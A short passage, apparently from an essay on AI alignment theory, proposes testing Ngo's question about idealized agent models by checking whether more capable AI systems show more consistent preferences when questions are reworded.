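Researchers could also test Ngo's question about the limiting case without waiting for superintelligence. They could measure whether AI systems come closer to the ideal models as they become more capable, for instance whether their preferences become more consistent when a question is reworded. If they did, it would be more reasonable to use the ideal as a guide to future systems. If they did not, Ngo's original scepticism would look better than his current view. This test would not persuade people who think superintelligence will differ completely from anything that exists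 today. They can dismiss any result about current systems, but for the same reason they cannot use those systems to support their own theories.
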